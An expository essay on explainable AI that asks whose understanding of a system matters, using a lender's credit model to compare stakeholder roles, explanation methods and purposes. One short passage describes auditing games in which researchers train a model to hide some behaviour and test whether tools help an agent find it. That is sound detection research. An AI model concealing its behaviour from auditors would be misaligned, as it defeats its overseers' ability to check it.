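# Explainable AI and its audiences: who should be able to understand an AI system, and how well

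## What it means for an AI system to be understandable to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make AI systems understandable to people. Much of the need for it comes from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to solve a problem instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders, employers and hospitals use such programs to help make decisions about people, and often nobody involved can fully explain how the program reached a result. Researchers broadly agree that this is a problem, but they agree less on who should be able to understand the system. An engineer may understand a model that makes no sense to a person it helped turn away.

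Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes how developers would build a model that predicts how likely a lender's applicants are to fail to repay a loan. A learning algorithm correlates details about earlier applicants, such as income, age and home address, with whether each person repaid on time. The finished model uses a new applicant's details to estimate the risk. If a loan officer refuses the loan largely because of that estimate and the applicant asks why, the officer can offer little beyond the estimate itself.

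### Why a trained model can be a black box to its makers

The loan officer could pass the question on to the engineers who built the model, but they may not know either. On Zednik's account, developers choose the architecture (a neural network, a decision tree or some other structure with adjustable numbers, called parameters), the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and the data from which the model learns. They do not usually choose the parameters' final values. Training sets those values, which determine how the model treats an applicant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

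Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses a neural network in which each unit does a very simple calculation. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends a signal onward if the total passes a threshold (Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ > θⱼ for unit j). When the network gets a training example wrong, the algorithm changes the weights. The engineers know all this and can print out every weight, but they often cannot say what a given unit contributes to the result, because a large network can have hundreds of billions of connections whose effects do not simply add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar account of general-purpose models, which spread information so widely across their neurons that researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a particular behaviour.

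An AI system is a black box when people can see what goes in and what comes out but don't understand how it gets from one to the other. More access to the system would not necessarily help. Zednik points out that many neural networks internally represent abstract properties that match no individual parameter, so a full list of weights may be the wrong thing to know. According to Fleisher, even if researchers found out which features of the world each part of a network tracks, those features would probably be complicated combinations that look arbitrary to people.

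Developers accept this because a learning algorithm that sets its own parameters can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The loan officer and the applicant would not understand even a much simpler model, so their difficulty differs from the engineers'. An influential definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys applies to all of them. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) discusses scientific simulations in which a computer performs more steps than any person could check. Humphreys calls a process opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that time. He calls it *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

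Zednik applies this to machine learning and stresses that opacity is always a particular agent's lack of knowledge. An "element" can be a step in the computation or a state the system passes through. It is relevant to someone who can cite it to explain the output, and different people can use different elements. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to include. At the lender, the clerk who types in applications needs to know what to enter in the income and address fields and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the model needs to know about its parameters or its internal representations. The applicant has no use for either, and probably wants to know which facts about them counted against their application.

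Whether a model is explainable therefore depends on who needs to understand it. A lender's engineer may understand a model that a loan applicant can't. This holds even for models that experts regard as transparent. Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) class it as transparent in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey of the field, but add that non-experts may still need a separate explanation of it, mainly in pictures. A lender that replaces its neural network with logistic regression makes its model easier for engineers and auditors to understand, but may not make it any easier for applicants.

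The "at a time" in Humphreys's definition matters too, because developers keep changing their systems. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where a new version of a model gives a different output for the same input and its users cannot say why. A doctor may have learned over months when to trust a diagnostic system, and an update can make that knowledge out of date without warning. Sometimes nobody has recorded what changed. Even when a record exists, a clinician in the middle of acute care may have no realistic chance of reading it, or may find it too technical to use.

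Institutions also withhold explanations by choice. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. He calls this shallow opacity, and distinguishes it from "standard" opacity, where the experts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" opacity, which no expert effort could remove. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that the technical difficulty gets too much attention. They argue that organisations can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable algorithm but often decline to, citing trade secrets or the danger that applicants will game the system. A refused applicant cannot tell these situations apart, but they call for different remedies, because better explanation methods achieve nothing if the bank withholds the reasons,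 and a duty to disclose achieves less if the bank's own engineers do not know them.

### Explanation and understanding

An explanation is information given to a person, who may or may not come to understand the system better as a result. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) base their account of the whole field on this difference between explanation and understanding. In their model, an explanation method produces information, a person works through it and comes to understand the system better, and that understanding helps meet the person's need, such as checking that a decision was fair. Any of these steps can fail. Langer and colleagues complain that researchers had mostly invented new methods without testing whether they met anyone's needs, except perhaps those of developers.

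Fleisher is more specific about what the recipient gains. He argues that people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the explanation's causal information, though he leaves room for other routes to understanding. An applicant who understands that low income led to the refusal can infer that a better-paid job might change the outcome and that a new telephone number would not. A feeling of insight is not enough. Understanding also comes in degrees. For example, a student of Newtonian mechanics understands something about why objects fall, although the theory is strictly speaking false and a specialist in relativity understands more. Fleisher's standard is therefore easier to meet than Humphreys's, under which a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element of it.

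Suppose the lender says that the applicant's income was too low. Fleisher sets two conditions for this to be a proper justification. Income must really have driven the decision, and the applicant must be able to understand the explanation. A simple explanation based on income fails the first condition if the model was responding to something else, and a complete printout of the model's parameters fails the second. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the system did.

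Whether someone needs to understand a model that works well seems to depend on what they want to know. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that extensive testing can justify relying on a model's outputs even if its workings remain opaque, an argument Boge discusses in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*. This seems right for a lender that only wants to know whether its scores are accurate across thousands of loans, but it does not help the applicant much. As Müller observes, a person who asks why a bank rejected their credit card application wants reasons that would justify the decision, and the model's accuracy on average is not a reason to reject that particular person.

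### The main kinds of explanation

The most direct approach is to use a readable model in the first place, such as a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many tasks these models are about as accurate as black boxes. Fleisher reports that many developers reject this claim for tasks like image recognition and translation.

If the lender keeps its black box, it can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. LIME, a well-known method, makes many copies of the refused application with altered details, such as a different salary or a smaller debt. It runs the copies through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Critics call the result a rationalisation,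 because the formula works quite differently from the model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher answers that scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are false in places. That seems a good answer in principle, but the explanation helps the applicant only if the formula closely matches the model for cases like theirs, and Fleisher accepts that some high degree of faithfulness is necessary.

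A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have rated them an acceptable risk if their debts had been smaller. This advice may no longer hold after the lender updates the model.

Other researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to work out what the parts of a network represent and how those parts combine to produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

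A user can also ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, why it gave an answer, but researchers disagree about how far to believe the reply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted the behaviour of other models, with and without seeing those models' explanations of themselves. The explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name a change to the input that would flip their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that size stopped making a clear difference beyond a modest level. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations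 are unlikely to come from real introspection, that they can vary between runs on the same input, and that asking for one may alter the answer. The positive results show that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but the prediction experiment tested only whether they helped other models, so it does not settle how much they would help a person such as a loan applicant.

### Definitions that name an audience

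An early definition of explainable AI comes from a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It covers techniques that let "human users" understand an AI system, trust it appropriately and manage it. Taken literally, "human users" includes a loan officer who works with the system but not the loan applicant, who never uses it.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead criticise this definition for overlooking purposes such as fairness. They define an AI system as explainable, given an audience, if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They call the audience the cornerstone of the field because both the choice of details and their clarity depend on who the audience is. But the definition does not specify who the audience should be. A lender could choose its own data scientists, give them charts they find clear, and call the model explainable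 even if no applicant had learned anything.

Langer and colleagues define the field by its "human stakeholders", meaning anyone who is involved in a course of action or affected by it, and they explicitly count loan applicants among the affected. They admit that their classes of stakeholders come mostly from computer science and may miss some groups. They also expect some stakeholders' demands to be unjustifiable, but leave open which ones. For example, someone who did badly on a personnel test may want to know why, and the answer could let later candidates game the test. They propose judging such demands by context, ethics and law, which is sensible, but they do not say who should judge.

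Fleisher comes closest to saying whose understanding matters most. He calls a system transparent and interpretable if the relevant stakeholders can understand it: its developers, those who deploy it and "most importantly" those affected by its decisions. He puts the last group first because people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom through a decision are owed a justification for it. However, his formal definitions omit this ranking and call a model interpretable for a given stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it "to a sufficient degree". A model can therefore be interpretable for the developer but not for a loan applicant, and the definition leaves open whether the lender may still use it and how much understanding is sufficient. Fleisher's list also omits regulators and auditors, although he elsewhere mentions policy-makers as stakeholders who may lack the technical knowledge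 to follow a system.

Boge doubts that naming stakeholders can settle what makes an AI system understandable. In his view, explaining some aspect of a model to someone is only the immediate aim, and the ultimate aim depends on where people use the system. In medicine, it may be to get patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, and in law, to establish who is responsible for a decision. If he is right, a lender that has identified its stakeholders still has to decide what it wants the explanation to achieve.

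## Listing everyone who has a stake in the system

Before the lender can decide what to explain and to whom, it needs a list of everyone its credit model involves. The engineers, the loan officer and the applicant are obvious, but the list also includes the earlier borrowers whose data trained the model, the person at head office who chose the level of risk at which the lender turns people down, and a regulator who may ask to see how the model works. Researchers have proposed several ready-made lists, which differ mainly in whom they leave out or group together.

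### Six roles around one system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role in relation to the system. *Creators* build or own it. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions informed by those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are the people those decisions affect, *data-subjects* are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and *examiners* audit or investigate it. (EU law uses "data subject" more broadly, to include the loan applicant too.) The paper applies these roles to six scenarios, three of which appear here.

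| Role | Plainer name | Loan application | Medical advice | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developer | The lender's own staff or an outside firm | A software company, with doctors and researchers who help it | A legal software company |
| Operator | User | Customer-facing employees | Medical professionals | The judge or court staff |
| Executor | User, or a manager at the deployer | Senior employees | The doctor, the patient or both | The judge |
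| Decision-subject | Affected person | The applicant | The patient | The defendant |
| Data-subject | Training-data subject | Earlier applicants, and probably most users of financial services | Other patients and people in medical studies | Earlier defendants |
| Examiner | Examiner | Financial regulators and the ombudsman | A professional authority, such as the UK's General Medical Council | The defendant's lawyers, if there is an appeal |

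At the lender, the employee who deals with the applicant is an operator, while the executors are more senior. Tomsett and colleagues reason that senior staff set the rule that turns a risk estimate into an offer or a refusal, and the employee only passes on the result. (A loan officer who was free to override the estimate would be an executor too.) An applicant who asks why the lender refused them is asking both why the model rated them a high risk and why the lender refuses people with that rating. Even a perfect explanation of the model answers only the first question, and the senior staff are the people who can answer the second.

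The paper's authors could not agree on who the executor is in the medical scenario. The doctor chooses treatment options with the system's advice, and a medical authority would hold the doctor responsible for them. But the patient has the final say on treatment, or a parent or legal representative does if the patient is a child or is not of sound mind. The disagreement seems to come from treating two decisions as one. The doctor decides what to recommend, and the patient decides whether to accept it. A hospital can list both as decision-makers, but it has to remember that only the patient is also the affected person.

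In the bail scenario, the judge may both consult the system and make the decision. The defendant's lawyers have no role of their own until an appeal, when they become examiners. Tomsett and colleagues note that every system has creators, operators and executors, but that examiners are present only while somebody is auditing or inspecting it. Examiners are therefore easy to leave off a list drawn up at launch. An investigator reviewing an old decision also needs a record of that decision and its explanation, so a lender, for example, has to start keeping records before it knows who will want them.

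One person can hold several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once.

### Two other ways of dividing people up

The six roles have no separate place for the organisation that puts the system to use. Langer and colleagues call this organisation the deployer, and their other four classes are developers, users, affected parties and regulators. Having a deployer class helps if the lender bought its model from a software company, because the lender then chose to use a system it did not build. But the five classes merge operators and executors into "users", such as doctors, judges and loan officers, and leave out people whose data trained the model. "Regulators" is also narrower than "examiners", because Langer and colleagues mean the people who set the rules for a system's use, which excludes defence lawyers and internal auditors who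 only examine systems.

The five researchers who proposed the six roles also sorted people by their reasons for wanting explanations. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes four communities. Developers want to test and improve their applications, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, a group in which the paper includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Users want help deciding how to act on an output or justifying what they did. In one example, an insurer uses AI to decide whom to cover and at what price, and the paper classes the employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the clients all as "users".

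This scheme would put a lender's loan officers in the same group as the people they turn down, so it is a poor basis for deciding who should receive which explanation. It is more useful for describing who takes part in the debate. Preece and colleagues observe that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explainability and that users generally do not. A lender that took its list of stakeholders from published research would therefore rely mostly on what professionals think the other groups want. The six roles, with the deployer added as a seventh, seem the best practical starting point.

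### What a role does not reveal

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that lists of roles mix up what people know with what they need. A list that assumes creators are experts in machine learning, and so need detailed debugging tools, overlooks an auditor who would benefit from the same detail but lacks that expertise. Doctors and patients may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, or both as "executors", but they need different explanations because only the doctors have medical training. Needs also change as people learn, so a loan officer who has used a model for two years will have quite different questions about it than in the first week, even though their role is the same.

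The paper proposes describing people's knowledge and needs separately, instead of describing people by role. Knowledge can be *formal* (textbook theory), *instrumental* (skill in applying it with tools) or *personal* (what someone has learned from their own life and practice). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting (the "milieu"), which gives nine combinations. The paper divides needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and the immediate tasks people do to meet them. Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers about interpretability tools or their users, and report that it could describe all of them in finer detail than roles do.

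At the lender, an engineer may know the mathematics of the model but little about lending, while a loan officer has years of practice in judging applications. The applicant may know nothing about either, so a scale from "novice" to "expert" would put them at the bottom. But they know their own finances better than anyone, and they may know something about the milieu that the engineer does not. One of the paper's examples of such knowledge is redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The lender's model uses home addresses, and an applicant who grew up in a redlined neighbourhood might see at once why an explanation that mentions their address is alarming.

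The objection is right about what roles leave out, but roles are still useful. Knowledge alone would not distinguish an applicant who was refused a loan from a curious neighbour with the same education, though only the applicant has been harmed by the decision. A lender also could not fill in nine boxes for every person on its list. It can use roles to find people, then ask what the people in each role are likely to know and how much they differ.

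### Stakeholders who are not an audience

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes standard definitions for engineers who build systems that explain themselves. It defines a stakeholder as anyone with a vested interest, and an addressee as a recipient of an explanation. Every addressee is a stakeholder, but some stakeholders are not concerned with receiving an explanation, so being on the list does not mean that someone should receive one. The need for an explanation comes from a lack of understanding. Designers can treat people with similar needs as a target group and write for a typical member, who has the group's characteristic background knowledge and ability to take in information. For a smart coffee machine, the groups might be coffee drinkers, repair technicians and software developers.

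There is some evidence that many stakeholders do not want explanations. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and compiled the results into a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers. Only about half expressed interest in explanations, and several said they did not care or did not need to know how the system worked. Some relied on developers they trusted, and many preferred to try the system themselves.

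The sample does not show that half of all loan applicants feel the same way, because everyone in it was a mid-career or senior professional with a postgraduate degree, and several could ask an engineer when something puzzled them. A refused applicant cannot. People also cannot ask about a system they have never heard of, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that data-subjects may not know that anyone trained a system on their data. In other cases the deployer wants a stakeholder to learn nothing, as with the target in the same paper's military scenario. The lender should therefore write down why it leaves someone out of the audience, since "they are not interested", "they do not know about it" and "we would prefer not to tell them" call for different responses.

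### Whom explanations have served in practice

The best-known evidence on who receives explanations is *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the other thirty described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. In the paper's table of eight examples, engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None lists the affected people as recipients. One organisation produced counterfactual explanations for a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and even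 these went to engineers.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in its data, and organisations did not want outsiders to see them before an expert had checked them. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others might have leaked private information. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear method for deciding why they wanted an explanation. The sample was not representative, because most of the organisations in the second set of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, and about a third of the people were academics or came from civil society groups and think tanks. Such organisations are probably unusually interested in explaining themselves to outsiders, which makes the result more striking.

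More recent studies suggest the audience has widened, at least in intention. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people who had used explanation methods about a recent project. About 62% had intended their explanations for machine-learning specialists, 50% for experts in other fields and 29% for non-experts (they could choose more than one group). But 44% said they had found it hard to explain the results to end users. More than two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and fewer than a fifth in industry, so the figures reflect researchers' aims more than companies' practice.

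The evidence is better for finance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. The interviewees described explanations that reach business teams, auditors and regulators as well as engineers. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that the person at the end of the decision chain might hear only "no, because your balance is too low", while explanations become more technical further back, towards the auditors and developers.

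The pattern that Bhatt and colleagues found has reappeared with AI agents, which are newer systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with the help of other software. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), existing ways of explaining agents mainly help developers debug and monitor them.

None of the newer studies counts deployed explanations the way Bhatt and colleagues did, so they don't show whether a larger share now reaches affected people. Explanations do seem to circulate more widely inside banks than the earlier interviews suggested, but a lender should still assume that an off-the-shelf explanation tool was designed for engineers.

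### People who have to explain the system to someone else

Many people receive an explanation in order to pass it on, but most of the classifications above treat it as something the recipient uses. One participant in the Playbook interviews had to brief a commander and could only say, in effect, that this was the answer and he did not really know how the system had reached it. Hoffman and colleagues were surprised that participants spoke more often about other people's need to understand a system than about their own.

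A loan officer must justify a system's output whenever an applicant asks why. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) mentions managers and engineers outside machine learning who must do the same for customers and clients. These people need to understand more than the person they are talking to, because that person may ask a follow-up question.

Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who had explained a bank's credit model to a business team. The model drew on unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app, and the interviewee showed the team charts made with SHAP, a common feature-attribution method. The team was used to the coefficients of older statistical models and could not follow the charts, so the interviewee had to build what Evite and colleagues call a "translation layer", which described each input's effect in words. Another interviewee had language models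 turn the attributions into readable text, and a third stressed that people must keep checking such results by hand. Whoever does the translating can introduce mistakes that were not in the original explanation, but none of the standard lists of stakeholders includes a translator.

Hoffman and colleagues also name people whom short lists tend to miss, including trainers, procurement officers, the staff who connect the system to an organisation's other software, legal practitioners, rights advocates and guardians. Trainers have to teach users how the system works, how it fails and how it can mislead them. A procurement officer may decide whether the lender buys the model, before there are any loan decisions to explain.

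The interviews are also evidence against automatically giving each group its own kind of explanation. Nearly all the participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing. Lawyers and contract specialists, for example, may need similar explanations because neither group knows much computer science.

### General-purpose models and AI readers

The loan model does one job, and a single team could have built all of it. Suppose the loan officer also uses a large language model to draft a memo about each application. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who is accountable for the harm such models cause, distinguishes four groups around them. Providers train the underlying model and decide when to release it. Integrators build a product on it, with its own instructions, document search and interface. Deployers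 set the policies for the product's use and fit it into a workflow. Overseers check on the arrangement.

At least two organisations now fill the role that the creator had in the simpler system, and each knows things the other does not. The provider knows how it trained the model but may never have heard of the lender. The integrator knows which documents the product searches but cannot explain why the model interpreted them as it did. Both can change their part after release, and Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. If a memo wrongly describes an applicant as unreliable, the lender may have to ask two or three companies what happened. The lender should list each company separately, with what it can explain.

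The loan officer is still the user. The applicant is a third party who never types anything into the model and may not know it exists, even though the memo can lead the lender to reject them. If the lender also puts a chatbot on its website, the applicant becomes a user as well. The training-data subjects are no longer mainly earlier borrowers, because language models learn from text by huge numbers of people, most of them unconnected to the lender. Outside evaluators who test the provider's model are examiners, but they examine something different from what a financial regulator would. They can find out how the model behaves in general without learning how this lender uses it.

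Some readers of explanations may be AI systems. Tomsett and colleagues expected in 2018 that machines would increasingly fill these roles, and researchers now build explanation tools for AI agents to use. Barez and colleagues describe agents that investigate another model by choosing among interpretability methods, much as a human auditor might. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses an "auditing game" to judge such tools, in which researchers train a model to hide some behaviour and then measure whether a tool helps an agent uncover it. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models give agents no clear advantage. It is also uncertain whether success with planted behaviour would carry over to behaviour that arose by itself.

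An explanation that suits an AI reader may not suit a person. Machines handle structured, unambiguous information well, while people tend to benefit from narrative and context, according to *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that explain their own behaviour. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models built to be easy for AI agents to interpret, but leaves open whether people would find them easy too. An agent that audits the lender's model does so on someone's behalf, so it makes sense to list that person or organisation as the stakeholder and the agent as an additional reader. Otherwise the lender might produce explanations that work for the agent but that nobody at the regulator can follow.

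### Drawing up the list

It helps to follow the system through its life, because different people appear at different stages. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, give the example of a model that predicts whether farmed abalone, a kind of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. Developers question it while they are building it. Later the farm's employees want to know why it rejected a particular batch, auditors check whether it treats different groups of abalone consistently, and wholesalers ask for evidence that justifies the price. A lender could proceed in the same way:

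1. Go through the stages from collecting the data to handling complaints. At each one, write down who works on the system, who relies on it and whom it affects.
2. Give each person or organisation one or more roles from the list of seven (developer, deployer, user, decision-maker, affected person, training-data subject, examiner). If a role is empty, find out why. A model trained without personal data has no training-data subjects, but an empty "examiner" row usually means that nobody has complained yet.
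3. Ask the people on the list to whom they have to justify the system's results, and add anyone new.
4. Look for people who cannot speak for themselves and for those who speak for them, such as guardians and advocacy groups.
5. Note separately what the people in each role are likely to know, about lending and about their own circumstances as well as about AI.
6. Mark who is to receive an explanation, and give a reason for leaving out each of the others.

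A list can still go wrong when a broad entry hides the people within it who are hardest to serve. "Loan applicants" includes people who read poorly or rarely use a computer, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods serve such people poorly. It also reports that the methods can be less accurate for some races and genders than for others. The applicants also include blind people, who cannot see a coloured chart. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) reviewed 79 papers and concluded that the field's reliance on visual explanations is a serious barrier to access. The lender can deal with this by splitting an entry whenever some people in it could not use an explanation that works for the rest.

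Another mistake is to assign each person to only one row. An employee of the lender may apply for a loan there, and a past borrower whose data trained the model may apply for another. If the lender gives each person only the explanation for their most obvious role, the employee may get a technical account of the model and never learn why their application was rejected.

Finally, a person's role can be a poor guide to their ability. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that a senior developer may understand detailed measurements that a new member of the same team cannot yet interpret. People may also want or understand more technical detail than their role suggests. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed some people who were not developers but wanted detailed technical explanations, and a refused applicant may be a statistician.

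## Choosing the audience by the purpose of the explanation

The lender now has a list of stakeholders but must still choose which of them should be able to understand the credit model. Several philosophers argue that the lender cannot choose well until it decides what the explanation is for.

### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, draw on two ideas from the philosophy of science. One is that explaining means communicating information to an audience so that they understand something. The other is that understanding is the ability to draw the right inferences. Someone who has memorised a textbook on computers does not understand them if they cannot work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke. The purpose determines which inferences matter. A man who says he understands his fridge usually means that he can keep food fresh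 in it. If it breaks down, he may say that he does not understand it at all, because his purpose is now to repair it.

Their definition makes explainability relative to an explainer, an audience and a conversational context. A phenomenon (a model, a system or a single prediction) is explainable to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences about it that the purposes at issue in that context require. The question of how explainable the lender's model is therefore has no answer until someone names an audience and a purpose.

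Nyrup and Robinson use the definition to ask to whom the system needs to be explainable and why, which inferences those people must be able to draw, what information would allow them to, and who will supply it. Suppose the lender wants refused applicants to be able to correct mistakes. Applicants then have to be able to infer whether the lender used a wrong figure, so they need to see the figures that counted against them, which a loan officer or a letter can supply. Sometimes the solution is something other than more information, such as switching to a simpler model or teaching the lender's staff to reason better about the current one.

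Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a real model, which predicts whether patients with a disorder of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within twelve months. It was 88% accurate on patients it had not been trained on, and a hospital in Beijing used it in its daily work. The model's developers had good reason to describe it as interpretable, because it is a linear formula with only nine inputs. Each input is either a clinical fact, such as the patient's age, or a measurement of brain activity that a neuroscientist would recognise.

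That is enough for researchers who want to compare the model with earlier findings about the brain, but a physician deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital with different patients also needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. Some of the most important inputs measure activity in a brain network that childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and meditation can all affect, and nobody knows whether such differences would make the predictions less accurate. A physician treating a patient needs to know how much more confident to be if a blood test also suggests recovery. The test should add little confidence if it and the model both respond to the same brain activity, and the formula does not show whether they do. Physicians are the audience in both cases, but they need to know different things. A lender that names loan officers as the audience therefore also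 needs to specify what they will use the explanation for.

Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes of whoever is discussing whether the system is explainable, whereas other accounts, including the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues, start from what the stakeholders themselves want. A dispute about explainability can therefore be a dispute about what the audience *should* be able to do. A lender's lawyer might call its refusal letters clear because applicants can tell from them that their debts were too high. A consumer group might call the same letters useless because applicants can't use them to check whether the lender got the debts right. Both can be correct because they are judging the letters against different purposes. The definition does not settle which purpose matters more, and Nyrup and Robinson say that people have to argue about that on ethical grounds.

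### From handing over information to interacting

Nyrup has since revised the framework with five new co-authors. The 2022 version describes an explainer who conveys information to an audience. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation as an interaction, and argues that its quality depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and setting as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. One reason for the change is that research on explainable AI and research on AI literacy (teaching people to use AI in an informed way) have similar aims but are often done separately. The revised framework covers both, and the paper applies it to feature attribution, the design of an interface and classroom lessons about AI.

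The revision draws on Activity Theory, which studies what people do together with their tools and community. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) had already used it to analyse automated moderation among players of the online game League of Legends. The players had their own ways of explaining moderation, and the paper argues that a purely technical explanation tool would not fit smoothly into them. The lender's applicants are probably in a similar position, since many will discuss a refusal with a broker, a relative or strangers on a forum, and the lender's letter will be only part of that discussion.

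Mathur and Desai (2026) similarly complain in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers study explanations as fixed objects, although people increasingly receive them in conversation with an AI system, where timing, tone and what came earlier all affect the result. The paper offers three illustrative scenarios but no experiment, so it gives a reason to investigate the effect but does not show how large it is.

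The main consequence for choosing an audience seems to be that people's ability to understand is not fixed. If applicants cannot follow one document, the lender should conclude that the document is unclear to them, not that they are the wrong audience.

### Choosing the method last

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues for identifying the audience before choosing an explanation method. Organisations often do the reverse. He divides the problem into a *topic* (what to explain), a *stakeholder* (to whom), a *goal* (why) and an *instrument* (how), and holds that one ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers the end. The topic and the stakeholder together determine what somebody is supposed to learn, and the goal is what the learning is for. The lender should therefore work backwards from the goal to what the person must learn, and then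 to the instrument.

If one element changes, the others may have to change with it. For a refused loan applicant with no technical training, a plain account of the facts behind the decision is a better instrument than details of the model's internal processing, though the reverse may be true for an engineer. The topic can also change while the person stays the same. Buchholz imagines an applicant interested in machine learning who wants to know both why the lender turned them down and how the model works inside. He uses this case to argue against accounts like Zednik's, which derive what people need from their role alone.

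An explanation that serves one goal can mislead someone who has another. If a clerk types an income of £42,000 as £24,000, the lender might tell the applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. This counterfactual explanation helps the applicant contest the decision, because they know they earn more than that and can see that something is wrong. But if the applicant really does earn £24,000 and wants to qualify next year, the same explanation may mislead them. It describes how the model would treat a different income, but ignores how a person's circumstances change together. A better-paid job might mean a shorter record with the current employer, which may make the model more likely to reject them. Buchholz accepts this criticism, which comes from research on helping people to reverse automated decisions. He concludes that counterfactual explanations suit people who want to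 identify and contest a bad decision, but should not be used to tell people how to get a different decision later.

He also advises being as specific as possible about the purpose. "Explain the model to customers" rules out almost none of the available methods, whereas "Let a refused applicant check whether we had the right income" rules out most of them, although usually more than one will remain.

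### What, why, how and where

Zednik takes a different route to the same problem, through the work of David Marr, who studied vision and proposed three levels at which scientists can explain a system that processes information. The *computational* level concerns what the system does and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns how it does it, and the *implementational* level concerns where in the hardware the processing happens. Zednik assigns these questions to the people around the lender's model:

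- Operators ask *what* the system does. The clerk, for example, has to know that dates of birth go in with the year first.
- Executors, examiners and affected people ask *why*. A manager has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk of default. A regulator has to know whether the model treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.
- Developers ask *how* and *where*. They need to find the steps between input and output, because those are what they can change.

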